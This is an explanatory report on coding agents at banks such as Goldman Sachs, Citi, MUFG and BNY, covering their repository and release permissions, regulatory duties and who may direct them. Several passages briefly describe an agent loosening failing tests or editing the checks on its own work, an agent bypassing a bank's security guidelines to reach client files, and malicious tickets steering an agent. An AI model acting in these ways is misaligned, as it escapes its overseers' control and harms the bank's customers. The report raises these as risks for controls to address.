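# Autonomous coding agents in bank software engineering and the limits on their access

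## What is a coding agent, and how does a software change reach a bank's live systems?

A coding agent is an AI system that takes a software task, plans it, edits code, runs tests and returns a finished change. Banks write and maintain much of their own software, from payment systems to trading programs, and some, including Goldman Sachs and Citi, now give part of that work to agents. Anyone who changes a bank's software needs access to read the existing code, edit it, run it and release the new version to customers. Each bank decides how much of that access an agent gets. No bank appears to publish its settings, but the companies that make the tools publish what their products allow. GitHub, which stores code for other organisations and sells AI coding tools under the name Copilot, documents its permissions in enough detail to serve as a worked example, though a given bank may use other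 products or stricter rules.

### Assistants, agent mode and autonomous agents

Russell Kaplan distinguished coding assistants from agents in Goldman Sachs' *The Future of Software Engineering* (2025), a talk recorded that July with Marco Argenti, the bank's chief information officer. Kaplan is president of Cognition, a startup that makes the coding agent Devin and counts Goldman among its clients. He said an assistant responds in real time. The first popular assistants for programmers were code-completion tools, which suggest how to finish a piece of code as the programmer types. The programmer accepts or rejects each suggestion. With an agent, the programmer hands over a whole unit of work and does something else in the meantime. The agent may need tens of minutes or hours, and it returns code that it has already run, tested and revised. GitHub's *About agent management* gives a similar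 definition and adds that agents break a complex task into steps, use tools and adapt to human feedback.

Kaplan was describing his own product to a customer, so his claim that Devin returns code ready to merge into production systems calls for some caution. He qualified the claim himself, likening Devin to an army of junior engineers who still need steering and saying that an engineer should be able to step in and finish the work when a system gets 80% or 90% of the way to a solution. He also cited research estimating that the length of task an agent can handle doubles every seven months, so the comparison with junior engineers is probably out of date.

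His account has two categories, and much everyday use falls between them. In agent mode, a coding assistant carries out many steps by itself inside the programmer's editor while the programmer is present. (Cognition had just bought a similar product, Windsurf, which Kaplan recommended for tasks where a human should stay involved throughout.) GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* distinguishes agent mode from GitHub's autonomous agent mainly by where the work happens. Agent mode edits files directly on the developer's own machine, while the cloud agent works in a temporary environment that GitHub sets up for the task, and its changes go onto a separate copy of the code. *Explore Agentic Development*, part of the documentation for the widely used editor Visual Studio Code, emphasizes the developer's attention instead. Agents in the editor require the developer's active participation, while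 the cloud agent works in the background.

Where an agent runs probably affects its access more than how closely a programmer supervises it. An agent on a programmer's machine could reach whatever that machine can reach, including any passwords stored there, unless it is restricted. GitHub's *Application card* describes the default limits on Copilot CLI, a version of Copilot that runs in the programmer's command line. The tool can reach only the folder in which the programmer started it, and it asks permission before it modifies files or runs potentially dangerous commands. But the programmer can turn off these permission requests, and GitHub expects people who use its "autopilot" mode to do so. The tool can then work unattended with the same access. GitHub limits the cloud agent more tightly from the start, to one repository, one branch and one pull request per task, and ends every session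 after 59 minutes.

### From ticket to live service

An invented example can help explain those terms. A bank runs a payments service, a program that takes customers' instructions to pay somebody and passes them to a payment network. The service sends its messages using a library, which is ready-made code that outside programmers maintain. They have just fixed a security flaw in the library, and the bank wants the new version. This is ordinary work for an agent, and GitHub lists such upgrades among the intended uses of its cloud agent. However, the new version also resends a message when the network does not answer in time, which is an improvement for a weather app but can make a bank customer pay twice.

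The work begins with a ticket, a written request in the bank's list of jobs. According to GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations*, anyone with read access can open one, but the cloud agent acts only on requests from people with write access. That restriction matters because the ticket's text becomes the agent's instructions. A carelessly written ticket leads to a poor change, and a malicious one could make the agent do something it should not, which is why GitHub filters out hidden characters that might conceal instructions. In this case an engineer has written "upgrade to the latest version" but has not mentioned repeated messages.

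The agent now needs the repository, the store that holds the program's code. GitHub compares it to a project's folder that also keeps the history of every file. Opening it requires read access, and the risk at this step is that the agent might send confidential code outside the bank. To edit the code, the agent creates a branch, a parallel version of the repository that leaves the main version unchanged. It changes the library's version number, adjusts a few lines that don't work with the new version, and saves the result as a commit, a recorded change. Pushing the branch to the shared repository requires write access. A bad edit does little damage there as long as nobody runs or accepts it.

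Besides editing code, anyone with the write role on GitHub can approve other people's changes, accept changes into the code, rewrite the automated test procedures, replace stored passwords and create releases. Rules on particular branches can remove some of these powers. GitHub separately restricts its own cloud agent, which can push to only one branch and never directly to the main one. A bank that gave another agent an ordinary programmer's account would presumably give it all these powers, unless the bank added its own restrictions.

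The next step is testing. A pipeline is the set of automated steps that build, test and release code, and its tests usually start automatically when somebody commits a change. They run the new version in a test environment, a copy of the service with made-up customers and a stand-in for the payment network. Starting the pipeline requires permission, and when the cloud agent proposes a change, GitHub by default does not run the pipeline until a person with write access approves it. The pipeline's own access to other systems matters just as much. It logs in to them through a service account, a login that belongs to a program rather than a person. On Google Cloud, these accounts have no password and cannot sign in through a browser. BYU–Hawaii's *Service account standards*, the university's internal rules, add that a service account's privileges must not depend on any particular person's, so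 that the system keeps working when an administrator's permissions change.

A service account proves its identity with a secret, which is a key, token or password that gives a program access to another system. GitHub's *Secrets* explains that a pipeline on GitHub can read a secret only if somebody has explicitly included it in the pipeline's instructions. If somebody includes the live payment network's key instead of the test key, the tests make real payments. An agent with permission to edit the tests could also loosen one that fails. Neither happens in the invented case. The stand-in network always responds promptly, so the library never needs to send anything twice, and every test passes.

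The agent then opens a pull request, a proposal to bring its branch into the main code. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, the page for a pull request contains a description and discussion, the history of commits, the test results, a line-by-line comparison of old and new files, and a box that shows what is still required before the change can be accepted. Someone with only read access to a repository can open a pull request by making a personal copy, changing it and proposing the result. A bad pull request does harm by misleading other people. This one accurately describes a security upgrade with all tests passing.

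A colleague has to approve the change. On GitHub, anyone who can read the repository may comment, but an approval counts towards a required review only if the reviewer has write access. Library upgrades are awkward to review because the comparison of old and new code shows a new version number and a few adjusted lines, but not the thousands of lines that changed inside the library. A reviewer who looks only at the comparison will miss the new behaviour. If an agent could approve its own work, no colleague would have to look at even the comparison.

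Financial regulators pay particular attention to this step. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024) sets technology risk rules for financial firms. Its Article 17, as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 17 ICT change management*, requires firms to keep the functions that approve changes independent of those that request and implement them. It applies to all software changes, so it presumably covers those an agent wrote. Singapore's guidelines, as summarised by the law firm WongPartnership in *MAS Releases Revised Technology Risk Management Guidelines*, ask firms that automate development, testing and release to keep duties separate in those stages. In the United States, the credit union regulator NCUA (2024) announced a booklet that helps examiners assess how firms develop software and manage changes to it.

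Once the pull request is approved, somebody merges it, which makes the change part of the main code. The write role is enough for this unless the bank has added branch protection, which sets conditions such as passed tests and approvals. On GitHub, only an administrator can change those conditions or merge without the required approvals. After a bad merge, colleagues' new branches will start from the faulty version, and the next release will contain it. The code itself is still easy to repair, because GitHub can generate a pull request that reverses an earlier one.

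Release puts the new version into production, the live systems that hold real customer data and move real money. (GitHub uses "release" for the packaged software and "deployment" for installing it.) GitHub's *Deployments and environments* describes an approval gate that a bank can place here. The bank names up to six people or teams, and one of them must approve before the installation runs. Until then, the pipeline cannot read the secrets that production needs, according to GitHub's instructions for setting up environments. The person who starts a release can also approve it unless the bank forbids this in the settings, and administrators can bypass the gate unless the bank turns that ability off. A mistake at this point sends a fault to every customer at once, or releases a sound version at a bad time.

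The service then runs under its own service account, which has the authority to instruct the payment network. Repository permissions don't limit what it can do at this stage. Engineers with production access may be able to restart the service, change its settings or correct its database, depending on what the bank allows. A command they type in production can take effect immediately, without a branch, test or reviewer. On the invented bank's first busy afternoon, the network responds slowly, so the library resends its messages and some customers pay their rent twice.

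### Why the same error costs more in a bank

If a newspaper's website used the same library for its comment section, some comments would appear twice and a moderator would delete the copies. The bank's engineers can undo their change, perhaps within the hour, by reinstalling the old version. That stops further double payments but doesn't recover the money already sent to accounts at other banks. The sending bank generally has to ask for that money back, and the recipient may have spent it.

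The effects of an outage differ in a similar way. A failure in a bank's internal reporting tool delays staff, while a failure in its payments service leaves customers unable to pay at the till until engineers repair the fault.

An agent that can only read code can still do damage if sensitive code it reads leaves the bank. A trading program, for example, contains the rules by which the bank decides what to buy and sell, and at what price. A competitor who read them could copy the method or trade against it, and reversing a pull request would not undo the leak.

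These comparisons are inferences from how banks work, and they do not quantify the difference. They are consistent with GitHub's advice. Although GitHub has an interest in selling agents, it names financial platforms as a sensitive domain and urges caution with agents wherever their actions are irreversible or highly consequential.

### The four access decisions

A bank that adopts a coding agent has to decide what the agent can read. The payments upgrade required access to one repository. Access to more repositories might help an agent find other programs that use the same library, but it also increases how much could leak.

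A bank has to decide which branches and which kinds of file a coding agent may change. Limiting the agent to one branch keeps its work away from the main code. But tests and pipeline instructions are commonly stored in the same repository as the program, so an agent with permission to edit everything in a branch can also edit the checks on its own work.

The bank must decide separately what the agent may run, because the same command can be harmless in one environment and dangerous in another. A test that sends a thousand payments is routine on a simulated payment network, but with a key to the live network it could send a thousand real payments. The bank therefore has to choose the environment, the service account and the secrets together.

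Finally, the bank decides what the agent can release, which depends heavily on how the bank's pipeline works. Argenti told Kaplan about a website he had built with Devin for his recording studio. Each change he commits to the site goes live automatically, so anyone allowed to commit can also release. If a bank's pipeline installed every merged change in the same way, an agent allowed to merge could put code into production without a production login.

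## Which banks use coding agents, and for what work?

Goldman Sachs and Citi both adopted Cognition's agent Devin in mid-2025. Public information about how they use it comes mainly from executives' remarks to journalists and investors. The executives have said a fair amount about the work and the savings they hope for, but much less about what the agents can access.

### Goldman Sachs' pilot

Goldman's plan became public in July 2025, when Argenti told CNBC that Devin would be "like our new employee". The bank intended to launch hundreds of instances (running copies of the agent, each with its own task) and might eventually launch thousands, according to *Goldman Sachs doesn’t have to hire a $180,000 software engineer* (Fore, 2025). They would work beside nearly 12,000 human software engineers. Argenti expected the engineers to describe problems coherently, turn them into prompts (written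 instructions for an AI system), and supervise the agents' work. Goldman was still hiring engineers at the time.

American Banker's *Citi is rolling out agentic AI to its 40,000 developers*, from about the same time, describes Goldman as testing Devin ahead of an expected rollout to its developers. This is probably more accurate than Fore's account, which treats Devin as already "hired", because Argenti was talking about what the bank was going to do. A thousand instances of Devin also aren't comparable to a thousand employees, because the number of instances is a poor guide to the amount of work. One engineer can start several in a morning, and each may run for ten minutes or for hours.

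The best-known figure from the pilot is a three- to fourfold gain in productivity, which Argenti offered as a hope, not a measured result. Fore reports it as a comparison with earlier AI tools, but the wording doesn't settle whether Argenti meant that each engineer would produce three to four times as much software or that the gain would be three to four times the gain from those tools. The second may be much smaller. David Griffiths, then Citi's chief technology officer, told American Banker that developers who regularly used GitHub Copilot became 5% to 15% more productive. If Goldman's earlier tools brought similar gains, three to four times those gains would be between 15% and 60%.

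What became of the pilot is less clear. Argenti spoke with Kaplan on July 18, 2025, four days after Fore's article. Goldman Sachs published the talk with a notice that the opinions expressed may not reflect the bank's institutional views, so the recording is weak evidence of its policy. Cognition's home page, which lists company news up to July 2026, still links to the talk. This suggests that the relationship has continued, or at least that Cognition still finds it useful to advertise, but it does not show how many instances Goldman runs. The 2025 accounts did not list the agents' tasks or describe their permissions.

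### Citi's rollout

Citi came to Devin after about a year with less autonomous tools. It had begun giving GitHub Copilot to its 40,000 developers, and in 2024 it launched Citi Squad, an AI tool that reviews code. Citi then started using Devin in July 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Cognition CEO Projects Citi Could Save About $1.5 Billion in 2026* (2026). Griffiths told American Banker that Copilot differs from Devin in much the way that Kaplan distinguished assistants from agents. (Griffiths has since changed jobs. He became Citi's group head of AI in summer 2026, as McMurray (2026), in *Citi hired a new chief technology officer from UBS*, reported.)

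American Banker describes a typical job in which a developer tells Devin to upgrade a library. The agent looks through all the code in the repository, works out which files need to change and tests the likely effects. It presents its findings to a person for review and approval, and it generates and documents the changes. Citi's developers also used Devin to translate software from one programming language into another, apply patches when vendors issued updates, and write documentation and tests. Griffiths advised against asking Devin to build a complicated feature from start to finish.

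Griffiths said Citi did not allow agents to deploy code. They produced "artifacts", meaning proposed changes and documents, which a human developer accepted only after automated testing and human review. Cognition, however, advertises on its home page that Devin "ships production code on its own". These statements can both be true, because Cognition is describing what its product can do, while Griffiths was describing what his bank permitted.

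Citi also limited its agents to material from its internal repositories. It used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a chosen collection of documents and passes the results to the AI model along with the task. The agents could not fetch code from the web. Upgrading a library requires code written outside the bank, so Citi presumably keeps approved versions of libraries on its own systems, as large companies often do. The restriction doesn't establish whether a given agent could search all of Citi's repositories or only a few.

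Some of Griffiths' other claims were too strong. He said that Citi's agents always worked in a compliant way because the bank gave them its own documentation and best practices, and that an agent gives a consistent result every time, while 100 developers might not. Language models' output normally involves some chance, so two runs of the same task can differ. Good documentation makes the results more uniform but doesn't guarantee that they are correct or comply with the bank's rules. If agents were as reliable as he said, there would be much less need for the quality checks, automated testing and other controls he listed in the same interview.

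Griffiths also disliked Argenti's comparison of an agent to a new employee, saying that agents are technology systems that need identities, entitlements and security. Sumeet Chabria, whose consultancy ThoughtLinks works with several large banks, told American Banker that many banks were debating this question. Some described agents only as assistants to employees, and others talked about autonomous "digital workers". A bank that thinks of an agent as a new colleague might give it an ordinary programmer's account instead of working out which permissions it needs.

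### How much Citi uses Devin

Citi's chief executive, Jane Fraser, said on the bank's earnings call of October 13, 2026 that 14,000 of its engineers used Devin, which she called Citi's main agentic coding tool. Mint's *Indian IT firms get smaller slice of tech spending by global banks* quotes the remark, and Shao (2026) quotes part of it in *Cognition launches Devin Bots to compete with OpenAI's Dots and Anthropic's Duet*. If Citi still had about 40,000 developers, and if it counts engineers and developers the same way, roughly 35% of them were using the agent. Fraser did not say how often they used it, so the figure may include engineers who give Devin one small task a month as well as those who rely on it every day.

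Fraser also said that Devin made it much more efficient to do work in-house, and that Citi's spending on technology vendors had fallen 30% in a year because the bank had been taking work back from outside suppliers. The 30% fall does not show how much Devin contributed, because a bank can also cut vendor spending by hiring people, moving existing staff or cancelling projects.

Cognition's chief executive, Scott Wu, went further and projected that Citi could save about $1.5 billion in 2026. EconoTimes, which reported the projection, stressed that Citi had not reported any such saving. If the $1.5 billion came entirely from a 30% fall in vendor spending, Citi would previously have been paying its technology vendors $5 billion a year. EconoTimes does not give Citi's actual vendor bill, so the projection is difficult to check, and Wu has an obvious interest in a large number. In the same article,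 EconoTimes reported that product launches built with Devin finished 30% to 40% faster than earlier ones, but did not say who measured this or how.

Griffiths estimated in 2025 that agents made certain tasks two to 20 times as fast. The estimate covers those tasks, not a developer's whole week. If library upgrades took up a tenth of a developer's week and Devin did them 20 times as fast, the developer would save 9.5% of the week, minus the time spent writing the instructions and reviewing the result. That would still be worthwhile across thousands of developers.

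Citi also estimates that it saves about 100,000 hours a week through automated code reviews, a figure that often appears near Devin but has little to do with it. American Banker reported the estimate, along with Citi's count of 740,000 reviews completed by Citi Squad. Spread over 40,000 developers, the saving comes to two and a half hours each per week. Citi was already claiming it when the Devin rollout began, and Fraser again gave the same figure in Citi's *2026 Investor Day* (2026), the transcript of an event held that May. The lack of change is a little odd, and Citi may simply have been repeating an old estimate.

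The limits that Griffiths described may have changed since 2025. He expected developers to give Devin more complex tasks over time. In *Citi AI Summit 2026*, Purushotham (2026), a Citi executive, recounts a discussion with Griffiths and explains that the bank chose to adopt AI early and refine its controls in parallel, because waiting for perfect metrics could have slowed it down. Griffiths maintained that safeguards were in place from the start. Even so, Citi could have loosened or tightened its rule against deployment by agents as it revised its controls. Fraser's remarks in October 2026, as Mint and Shao quote them, were about efficiency and cost, so they don't show whether the rule changed.

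### Arc

Citi has a separate agent project called Arc, a platform on which its developers build agents for other parts of the firm. The bank announced it on April 30, 2026, in *Introducing AI Agents* (2026). Devin works on the bank's software, whereas Citi's main example of an Arc agent is for client meetings in its wealth business. A banker there may spend hours gathering portfolio data, analysing market trends and modelling scenarios before a meeting, and Citi expects a team of agents to do that preparation in future. Developers get access to Arc first because they build the agents, and other employees will get it later.

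Griffiths described Arc to a reporter as a central "operating system" for agents. Axios' *Citi moves into agentic AI* (2026) reports that employees and managers can watch what an agent is doing and stop a task. Citi promised in its announcement that every agent will be "monitored, auditable and governed". These commitments are stronger than anything Griffiths said publicly about Devin's monitoring in 2025, but they apply to agents on Arc, and it is unclear from either account whether Devin runs there. Watching an agent also helps only if somebody notices a problem in time. A manager could interrupt an hour of research but probably couldn't stop an agent before it sent a bad message.

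People also use adoption figures loosely. Axios wrote that 180,000 Citi employees were already using the bank's AI tools. Citi announced that 180,000 had access and that more than 80% of them, or at least 144,000 people, used the tools regularly.

### Why upgrades and migrations came first

Griffiths chose simple, repeatable tasks because Devin could do them at Citi's scale and because he didn't want creativity in them. He wanted an agent to patch software the same way every time and write the same documentation. A large bank has a great deal of this work. If 300 of its programs use a library with a security flaw, somebody has to make 300 similar changes, and attackers can exploit any program that hasn't been patched. A bank that keeps agents away from this work therefore still faces the risk of patching too late.

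John Ratzan of the consultancy Accenture told American Banker that many banks had a backlog of development work and would use agents to clear it before looking for other productivity gains. Griffiths added that standardised programs are easier to change later, so each cleanup reduces the work needed for the next.

Another likely reason is that the results are easier to check, although Griffiths did not put it quite that way. For a new feature, people have to decide what the software should do before they can tell whether the agent got it right. An upgrade or a migration is mostly supposed to leave the software's behaviour unchanged, so engineers can check the new version against the old one without writing a new description of the correct results. If a bank translates an old program that calculates interest into a newer language, for example, engineers can run a million past accounts through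 both versions, compare the results to the cent, and investigate any difference.

This method can miss errors in cases the tests don't cover. In the payments example, no test covered a slow network. Old programs are especially likely to have rules that nobody wrote down, such as special treatment for a type of account the bank stopped offering years ago. If the comparison doesn't include an account of that type, the translation could drop the rule and still match on every case. Asking an agent to write more tests may help, but if it has misunderstood the old program, its tests could repeat the mistake. Someone who knows the program still needs to check which cases the tests cover.

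These reasons applied to the agents of 2025, and Griffiths said that more capable technology might eventually take on complicated features. In November 2026, Cognition introduced Devin Bots for larger jobs. They divide a project among several Devin agents and manage the work over days or weeks. Shao gives the example of building an Android version of an iPhone app and keeping it up to date as the original changes. The article names Decagon, Fireworks AI and Reducto as early customers, none of which is a bank, and describes Citi's 14,000 engineers as users of the existing Devin product. Even after agents become capable of more, a bank could still prefer to restrict them to upgrades, because a mistake in a payments program would do as much damage as before.

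### Other banks

Cognition's home page also links to customer pages for two Brazilian banks, Itaú and Nubank. Vendors choose to display customers that reflect well on them. The links are reasonable evidence that both banks have used Devin, but the home page gives no figures for either bank and does not describe their controls.

Announcements about AI in banks are often about something other than coding agents. American Banker reported that JPMorganChase had deployed generative AI to all of its 240,000 employees, but generative AI includes chatbots that summarise documents and draft emails, so this number does not show how many of the bank's programmers have an agent that can edit a repository. The publication's survey found that more than 27% of American banks spend over 20% of their technology budgets on AI, but this figure does not separate out coding agents either. Accenture's Ratzan thought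 that all banks would aspire to have coding agents, which is plausible, though Accenture sells advice on adopting such technology.

The table sets out the cases side by side. "Left open" means that the sources in the last column do not settle the point.

| Bank and tool | Date | Tasks | Scale | Disclosed limits | Left open | Type of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, Devin | July 2025 | Coding tasks on developers' behalf | Hundreds of instances planned, perhaps thousands later; nearly 12,000 engineers | Engineers supervise the agents | Permissions, results, later scale | Executive's remarks to the press, in Fore |
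| Citi, Devin | From July 2025 | Library upgrades, patches, translation between languages, tests, documentation | 14,000 engineers in October 2026 | In 2025: no deployment by agents, human review, code from internal repositories only | Frequency of use, each agent's repositories, whether the 2025 limits still apply | Executive's interview, in American Banker; earnings call, quoted by Mint |
| Citi, Arc (a platform for building agents) | April 2026 | Research, preparation and other business tasks | Developers first, other staff later | Monitoring and audit; staff can stop tasks | Whether Devin runs on it | Bank's announcement, by Citi; interview, in Axios |
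| Itaú and Nubank, Devin | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given | Everything except that they are customers | Vendor's home page, by Cognition |

### Agents that arrive through suppliers

Coding agents may also work on the software of a bank that has not bought any, because banks pay outside companies to write and maintain some of their programs, and those companies can use agents. Cognition's home page links to posts about Infosys and Cognizant, two large IT services companies with banks as clients.

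Suppose a bank hires such a company to look after an old lending system. The supplier's engineers need accounts that let them read and change the system's repository. If one of them hands a ticket to Devin, the agent starts with the access the supplier already has. The supplier might run the agent on the bank's systems, where the bank can restrict and monitor it, or under its own subscription, which could put the bank's code on computers that the supplier or Cognition controls. The bank can forbid this in the contract but may struggle to enforce the ban, because a pull request from a supplier's account can look much the same whether a person or an agent wrote the code.

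It can also be unclear who controls an agent's access settings. Shao reports that administrators decide which repositories and tools each Devin Bot can access. If a bank buys the product, those administrators are presumably its own employees. If a supplier buys it, they may work for the supplier, unless the two companies agree otherwise.

Suppliers are getting a smaller share of the big banks' technology work but still do a lot of it. Mint found that technology spending at six of the world's largest banks, including Goldman and Citi, had grown by 2.5% a quarter since September 2024. Over the same period, revenue from financial institutions grew by only 1.4% at 11 IT services companies, including Infosys and Cognizant. Mint attributes this to banks doing more of the work themselves. But TCS, India's largest IT services company, still took in $2.5 billion from banks and other financial institutions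 between July and September 2026. Citi has used Devin to take work away from suppliers, and suppliers have a strong incentive to use the same kind of agent to lower their prices and keep that work. A bank that wants to know which agents are changing its code will therefore have to ask its suppliers as well as its own engineers.

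## Who in a bank may direct a coding agent?

In October 2026 Goldman Sachs limited its most advanced coding tools to engineers, after letting bankers and traders use them for months. BNY, a large American bank that holds securities for investors, encourages all kinds of employees to build AI tools on a platform it controls. The Japanese group MUFG built its own version of a coding agent for part of its business. These banks disagree about whether someone who can't read code should have an agent write software for them, and about how to keep track of what gets built.

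### Goldman's reversal

Goldman originally gave coding tools to engineers and more general AI to everyone else. Under its early policy, which Argenti described in Mint's *Goldman Sachs deploys its first generative AI tool across the firm*, the bank put all its own uses of generative AI on one internal platform and restricted them elsewhere. Argenti had to deal with some frustration over the bank's ban on ChatGPT. By 2025, engineers had coding assistants such as GitHub Copilot, according to Finextra's *Goldman adopts measured approach to roll out of AI*. About 10,000 employees, including bankers and traders, had the bank's own GS AI Assistant, which summarises documents, drafts emails and analyses data. Goldman launched the assistant across the firm that June (Morris, 2025, *Goldman Sachs rolls out an internal AI assistant firm-wide*).

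The bank later relaxed this division. According to a Bloomberg report republished by NDTV, bankers could for some months use GitHub's tools and Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. Traders used them to monitor clients' trading, model changes in markets and positions, and produce text and graphics. In July 2026 Argenti praised this "vibe coding", which means telling an AI tool in ordinary language what a program should do and letting it write the code. He said non-technical staff had developed solutions and passed them to engineers to improve.

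Goldman updated its internal guidance in October to limit the tools to engineers. It exempted "strats", employees whose work combines trading, quantitative research and software engineering. The bank has 12,000 engineers and, by Finextra's count, had about 46,000 employees in 2025. The rule could exclude as many as 34,000 people, minus the strats, though many of them may never have used the tools. Bloomberg's report does not mention the Devin pilot, which was still under way in June according to American Banker's *#3 Marco Argenti gives Goldman Sachs coders an AI helper* (2026).

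This account is based on Bloomberg's reporting, which other outlets mostly rewrote. Bloomberg's journalists saw the guidance, and unnamed people told them about the traders' frustration and the exemption for strats. Goldman does not appear to have published the guidance, so it is unclear whether a trader can apply for an exception.

Goldman spokesperson Nick Carcaterra told Bloomberg that the bank makes tools available to find their best uses. It assesses factors including productivity and risk management during a period of experimentation, he said, then gives the tools to "those who are best suited to leverage them for the long term". He did not describe any particular failure. The reference to productivity could mean that the traders' programs saved too little time, or that engineers got more out of the same tools.

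Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Goldman Sachs’ tech boss says tracking individual AI usage isn’t useful*, reported that Argenti measures progress by how fast engineers move from an idea to production. By that measure, a trader's prototype counts for little until an engineer has turned it into a finished program. If the engineer has to rewrite it from scratch, the prototype may save only the time it would have taken to explain the idea.

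Cost is another plausible reason, but Carcaterra did not mention it in the statement. Bloomberg reported that banks are spending millions of dollars on AI tools and that JPMorgan wants employees to avoid the most expensive model for simple jobs.

The traders complained that they had lost tools that sped up their work. Experience at the Dutch bank ING makes this believable. Simon Bevan, its global head of electronic trading, said that vibe coding had cut the time to a working prototype from weeks to hours, according to Inc. Russia. ING used it for screens that show live prices, incoming trades and trading performance, similar to some of the tools Goldman's traders had built. However, a prototype built in hours may still need weeks of engineering before a bank can rely on it.

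Goldman had already restricted an AI product that year for a different reason. Reuters (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in April that the bank had barred its Hong Kong employees from all Anthropic products after consulting Anthropic and deciding to interpret their contract strictly. Other companies' models, including Gemini and ChatGPT, remained available there on the internal platform. The restriction depended on where employees worked, not their skills, so an engineer in Hong Kong presumably still can't use Claude Code.

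### BNY's platform

PYMNTS's *Goldman Benches Its Vibe Coders While BNY Lets Everyone Build* (2026) contrasted Goldman's decision with BNY's use of Eliza, an internal platform on which the bank runs more than 400 AI-enabled solutions. On such a platform, the bank typically chooses the AI models, decides what data they can reach and records what employees have built. Employees can then make their own tools without each choosing and installing separate software.

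BNY's chief executive, Robin Vince, makes the bank's case for wide access by arguing that adoption throughout a company will determine which firms succeed with AI (quoted in Ni, 2026, *BNY*). In April 2026, the bank told investors that more than half of its employees were building AI agents for their own work and that it had about 220 AI solutions in production, according to *BNY’s AI Strategy Signals a New Era of Platform Banking* (PYMNTS, 2026). BNY has tens of thousands of employees, so the builders far outnumber the solutions in production, and most of what they make is probably for personal use or still experimental.

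Building an agent on BNY's Eliza is different from directing a coding agent. An employee might set up an agent that sorts client queries without giving it access to any repository, much as Citi's developers use Arc to build agents for the wealth business. BNY reported that AI writes roughly 40% of its code, but that figure doesn't show who gives the instructions. The bank may well let everybody build agents but leave changes to its main systems to engineers.

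### MUFG's in-house tool

A coding agent consists of an AI model and a harness, the software that lets the model open files, run commands and use other programs. Stu Taylor, who leads AI for MUFG's global markets business outside Japan, said MUFG designed its own harness because Claude Code was too effective at accessing information and bypassing the bank's security and compliance guidelines, according to WatersTechnology's *MUFG builds internally compliant version of Claude Code*. In a Japanese version of the story, *MUFG、コンプライアンス対応の「Claude Code」を開発*, he calls Claude Code phenomenal but says publicly available harnesses are hard to control.

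An agent can bypass a guideline without malicious intent. Suppose a bank tells its staff not to give client files to AI tools, but an agent on an employee's computer can open the folder where the files are stored. While looking for data to test a program, the agent may find the files and use them. A bank that writes its own harness can leave out the function that opens that folder, or make the agent ask a person first. But the bank then has to maintain the harness, and an error in it could give the agent access to the folder again.

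Although part of MUFG has rejected Claude Code, the group's main bank is putting it to use in software development, according to FinWave Japan's *MUFG、AWSと生成AI活用を加速、全従業員が使いこなす「AIネイティブ企業」へ* (2026). In December 2026, Amazon's cloud business announced that the bank had prepared an environment for using Claude Code through Amazon Bedrock, a service that gives companies access to AI models. The two decisions can coexist because parts of a large group differ in their data and users. Taylor's job, for example, covers trading businesses, where an agent might come across clients' orders.

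Mizuho, another Japanese banking group, combines both approaches. Anthropic says Mizuho's engineers use Claude Code with a custom harness and an agent platform designed for auditing.

### The user's permission and the agent's permissions

A bank decides separately who may give an agent tasks and what the agent can access while doing them. Goldman's October rule, as Bloomberg described it, covers who may give tasks. MUFG's harness limits what the agent can access, whoever gives it the task.

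Suppose a trader and an engineer each start Claude Code on their own computer, and each agent has the same access as its user. The trader's agent might read clients' orders and the desk's positions but have no way to change the bank's payments program. The engineer's agent might be able to edit that program but not see any client's orders. (The match between user and agent breaks down if several people share an agent that has its own login.)

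Taking coding agents away from traders keeps the agents from reaching some confidential data and stops traders from creating programs that no engineer has seen. It doesn't limit engineers' agents, which can probably do more damage to the bank's main systems. A bank that restricts who may use agents still has to decide which repositories, branches and secrets the remaining agents can access.

An agent with access to only one folder of made-up data is fairly safe for anyone to direct, but a trader could still misunderstand the program it produces and rely on a wrong number. Limiting the agent's access doesn't remove the need for the user's judgement. GitHub's rule that only people with write access can give its cloud agent tasks partly links the decision about who may direct an agent to the decision about what it may access.

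A bank can choose users by training as well as by job title. According to OpenAI, MUFG required employees to complete online training before they could use ChatGPT Enterprise, a version of the chatbot for companies. That may be enough for a tool that mostly produces text. A few hours of training would not teach a banker to find a subtle fault in a program, but it could teach them when to ask an engineer.

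Goldman's exemption for strats suggests that the bank cares more about people's programming skill than their department. Man Group, an investment firm, made a similar distinction. Anthropic's *Trading signals that trade themselves* (2026) describes about 750 developers and quantitative researchers there using Claude Code within a set of rules and approved methods. The description advertises a talk at an Anthropic event, so it is better evidence of who uses the tool than of how well the rules work.

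### Restricting users or governing a platform

The best argument for restricting who may direct an agent is that a program can be wrong without looking wrong. A trader might ask an agent for a screen that shows which clients are trading less than usual. If the program counts cancelled orders as trades, the screen will look convincing and the desk will call the wrong clients. An engineer would be more likely to ask how the data records cancellations. Armstrong, writing in *City A.M.*, describes a new wave of "shadow AI", in which employees build applications without waiting for the central technology department. In *Is AI ‘vibe coding’ too good to be true?*, Armstrong adds that people often receive working code without fully understanding how it behaves.

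A restriction is also easy to enforce, since the bank can remove the software from most employees' computers. The restriction saves what those employees were spending on AI models.

But if engineers don't have time to build the screens traders want, some traders will use a spreadsheet, which is also a kind of program and often has no tests or reviewer. At MUFG, the office that monitors the group's compliance with an American banking law used to track its investments in Excel and Access, Microsoft's spreadsheet and database programs. Staff checked data on tens of thousands of companies and funds by hand, according to @IT's *三菱UFJフィナンシャルG、業務部門がリリース後に抱く「本当はこうしたかった」をどう解消？*. Because that office had never had a coding agent, its experience shows only that the alternative to a new program can be a large spreadsheet, not what staff do after losing an agent.

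Nobody has reported that Goldman's traders went back to spreadsheets. *Goldman Sachs streicht Bankern die KI-Tools*, a third-hand account in the Austrian newspaper Heute, says they still have the bank's own assistant. Such assistants can usually write a spreadsheet formula or a short script for someone to copy and run. If Goldman's can, the October rule limits what AI does by itself more than the amount of AI-written code on the trading floor.

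A governed platform deals with this problem by giving employees a permitted place to build. The bank can see that 15 people have made nearly the same report, ask an engineer to build one good version and switch off the rest. It can also find every tool that uses a faulty source of data. A bank that bans employees from building loses both the tools and this information.

The advantage depends on regular review. According to a benchmarking study summarised by WatersTechnology, a third of banks keep no logs for their generative AI models, and few systematically review the logs of employees' instructions. The study did not single out BNY, but a bank with 400 solutions and no regular review would know only that they exist. A platform also tends to accumulate tools whose makers have changed jobs, and BNY's published counts don't show how many of its solutions anyone still uses or checks.

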